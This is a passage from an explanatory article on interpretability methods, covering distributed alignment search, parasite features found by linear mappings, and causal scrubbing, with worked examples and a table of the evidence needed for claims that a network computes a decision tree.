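A real network rarely stores a test result in a few dedicated units. Distributed alignment search, another method from Geiger and colleagues, looks for the result by training a mapping that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher chooses how many of these coordinates should hold the result. Training adjusts the mapping, while the network's weights stay fixed, until swapping their values between inputs has the effect that the proposed algorithm predicts. The original version uses a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles.

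Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the method on a task with two levels. Each input has four vectors, and the answer is "yes" if the first two match each other and the last two match each other, or if the vectors in neither pair match. A tree could compare the first pair at the root and the second pair below it. The network had three layers of 16 units each and was more than 99% accurate.

Where the network seemed to store the two comparison results depended on the mapping used to find them. With rotations, swapping the results worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, whereas a more flexible, nonlinear mapping made the swaps work almost perfectly in every layer. The same kind of mapping also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

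Even a perfect score on this task would support only part of the computation claim. Both branches of the tree make the same second comparison, so no input leaves a test unused, and a swap can't show that an unused test is irrelevant. A task with a different second test on each branch, such as flight on one and petals on the other, would be better.

### When the mapping supplies the tree

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves that task, if there is no limit on the mapping between the two. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always have different activations and that, for every answer, each layer has some activations that lead to it.

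An example with four items shows how this could happen. The mapping can identify the canary from its activations and look up its three test results. When a swap changes the movement result, the mapping can choose activations that the network already classifies as "oak". The mapping then carries out the tree's computation, and the network only reads out the answer.

The problem also appeared in language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the correct answer is the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has a single split, which tests whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse order. With nonlinear mappings, this algorithm fit untrained models perfectly. It also fit small trained models that never learned the task, though less accurately.

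Rotations were more informative. In a model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores tracked the model's progress on the task. Flexible mappings also have practical limits. In the task with four vectors, an algorithm that first copies one whole vector scored only about 50% with every mapping. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but training may not find it, and it may not work on new inputs.

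A simple mapping isn't always safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear mapping can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network, one that distinguishes between inputs and one that changes the output. They call the combination a parasite feature.

For example, let g be −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and let the network choose "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. The subject is always singular, so n is −1, and the network never uses g to choose the verb. Suppose we describe the activations by g and n − g, which is a linear change of coordinates. A sentence about a man has g = −1 and n − g = 0. If we copy g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and keep n − g at 0, n becomes 1 and the verb changes to "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because keeping n − g fixed forces n to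 change with g.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a feature in Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear mapping of just two coordinates. They also give a proof that covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The same mapping seemed to find a much more plausible split in Llama 3.1 8B. When people add two-digit numbers, they check whether the last digits add up to more than 9 and, if so, carry a one. Copying the result of this check from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't reliably produce this change, but the slightly more flexible mapping could.

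Further checks suggest that the model doesn't use this feature to add. Removing the two directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of mapping could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which addition would never require.

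The most direct check was to move the activations to many points in the plane of the two directions and record the output at each. For an ordinary grammatical feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, each input's activations lay in the region that produces that input's answer. For the carry feature, the inputs were separated along one direction, but the output changed along a perpendicular one. The successful swaps therefore weren't evidence that the model tests for a carry, though it may well do so somewhere else.

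For a tree, this means a mapping could attach a test to a branch where the network never uses it. A good control is to give the same method a deliberately wrong tree, such as one that uses the petals test to separate the canary from the salmon. If the wrong tree scores as well as the proposed one, the method can't show which tree the network uses. It also helps to fix the type of mapping in advance, evaluate it on inputs it wasn't trained on, and repeat the search on an untrained network.

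### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions mostly test whether swapping activations changes the answer in a predictable way. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes all the swaps that should leave the answer unchanged if the hypothesis is true. The researcher first specifies which part of the network computes each test. The method then replaces each part's activations with those from random inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and measures how much the network's performance drops.

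For a canary in the four-item tree, the movement part can come from any animal, and the flight part from any item that flies. The petals part can come from any item, including a rose, because the petals result doesn't matter for an animal. If the tree is right, the mixture should still produce "canary".

The linear four-item network fails this test. According to the tree, the bird–fish value doesn't matter for a rose, so replacing it with the value from any of the four items should leave the output for "can fly" at 0. The output instead becomes ½ with the canary's value and −½ with the salmon's, and stays at 0 with the oak's or the rose's. The average output is still 0, but the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.125, so the researcher has to look at the error on individual inputs rather than the average output.

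A vague hypothesis passes too easily. If it allows every detail of the input to matter to every part, only identical inputs can be swapped, so performance can't change. A tree that makes many tests irrelevant on each path allows many more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. High average performance can also hide errors on a rarely used branch, so it helps to report results for each leaf.

### Evidence for each claim

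The three claims need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Comparisons to make | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function: the network's outputs equal a tree's | A conversion that covers every possible input (RENTT's trees cover only the activation patterns in their data), or high fidelity on new inputs for an approximate tree | The size of the tree and the difficulty of its splits, compared with those for an untrained network | High fidelity on the inputs used to build the tree |
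| Representation: classes lie inside broader classes | Small four-point departures, clear inner branches, and groups that reappear in new data and other training runs | Untrained networks, shuffled labels, random points with the same number of dimensions, and independent features | A clustering diagram, a high cophenetic correlation, or features that are active together |
| Computation: a later test matters only on one branch | Swaps of the first result that redirect the input, and swaps of unused results that leave both the answer and the scores unchanged | The same mapping on untrained networks and deliberately wrong trees, and removal of the proposed features | Accurate probes, broad distinctions learned first, or swaps that succeed only with a very flexible mapping |
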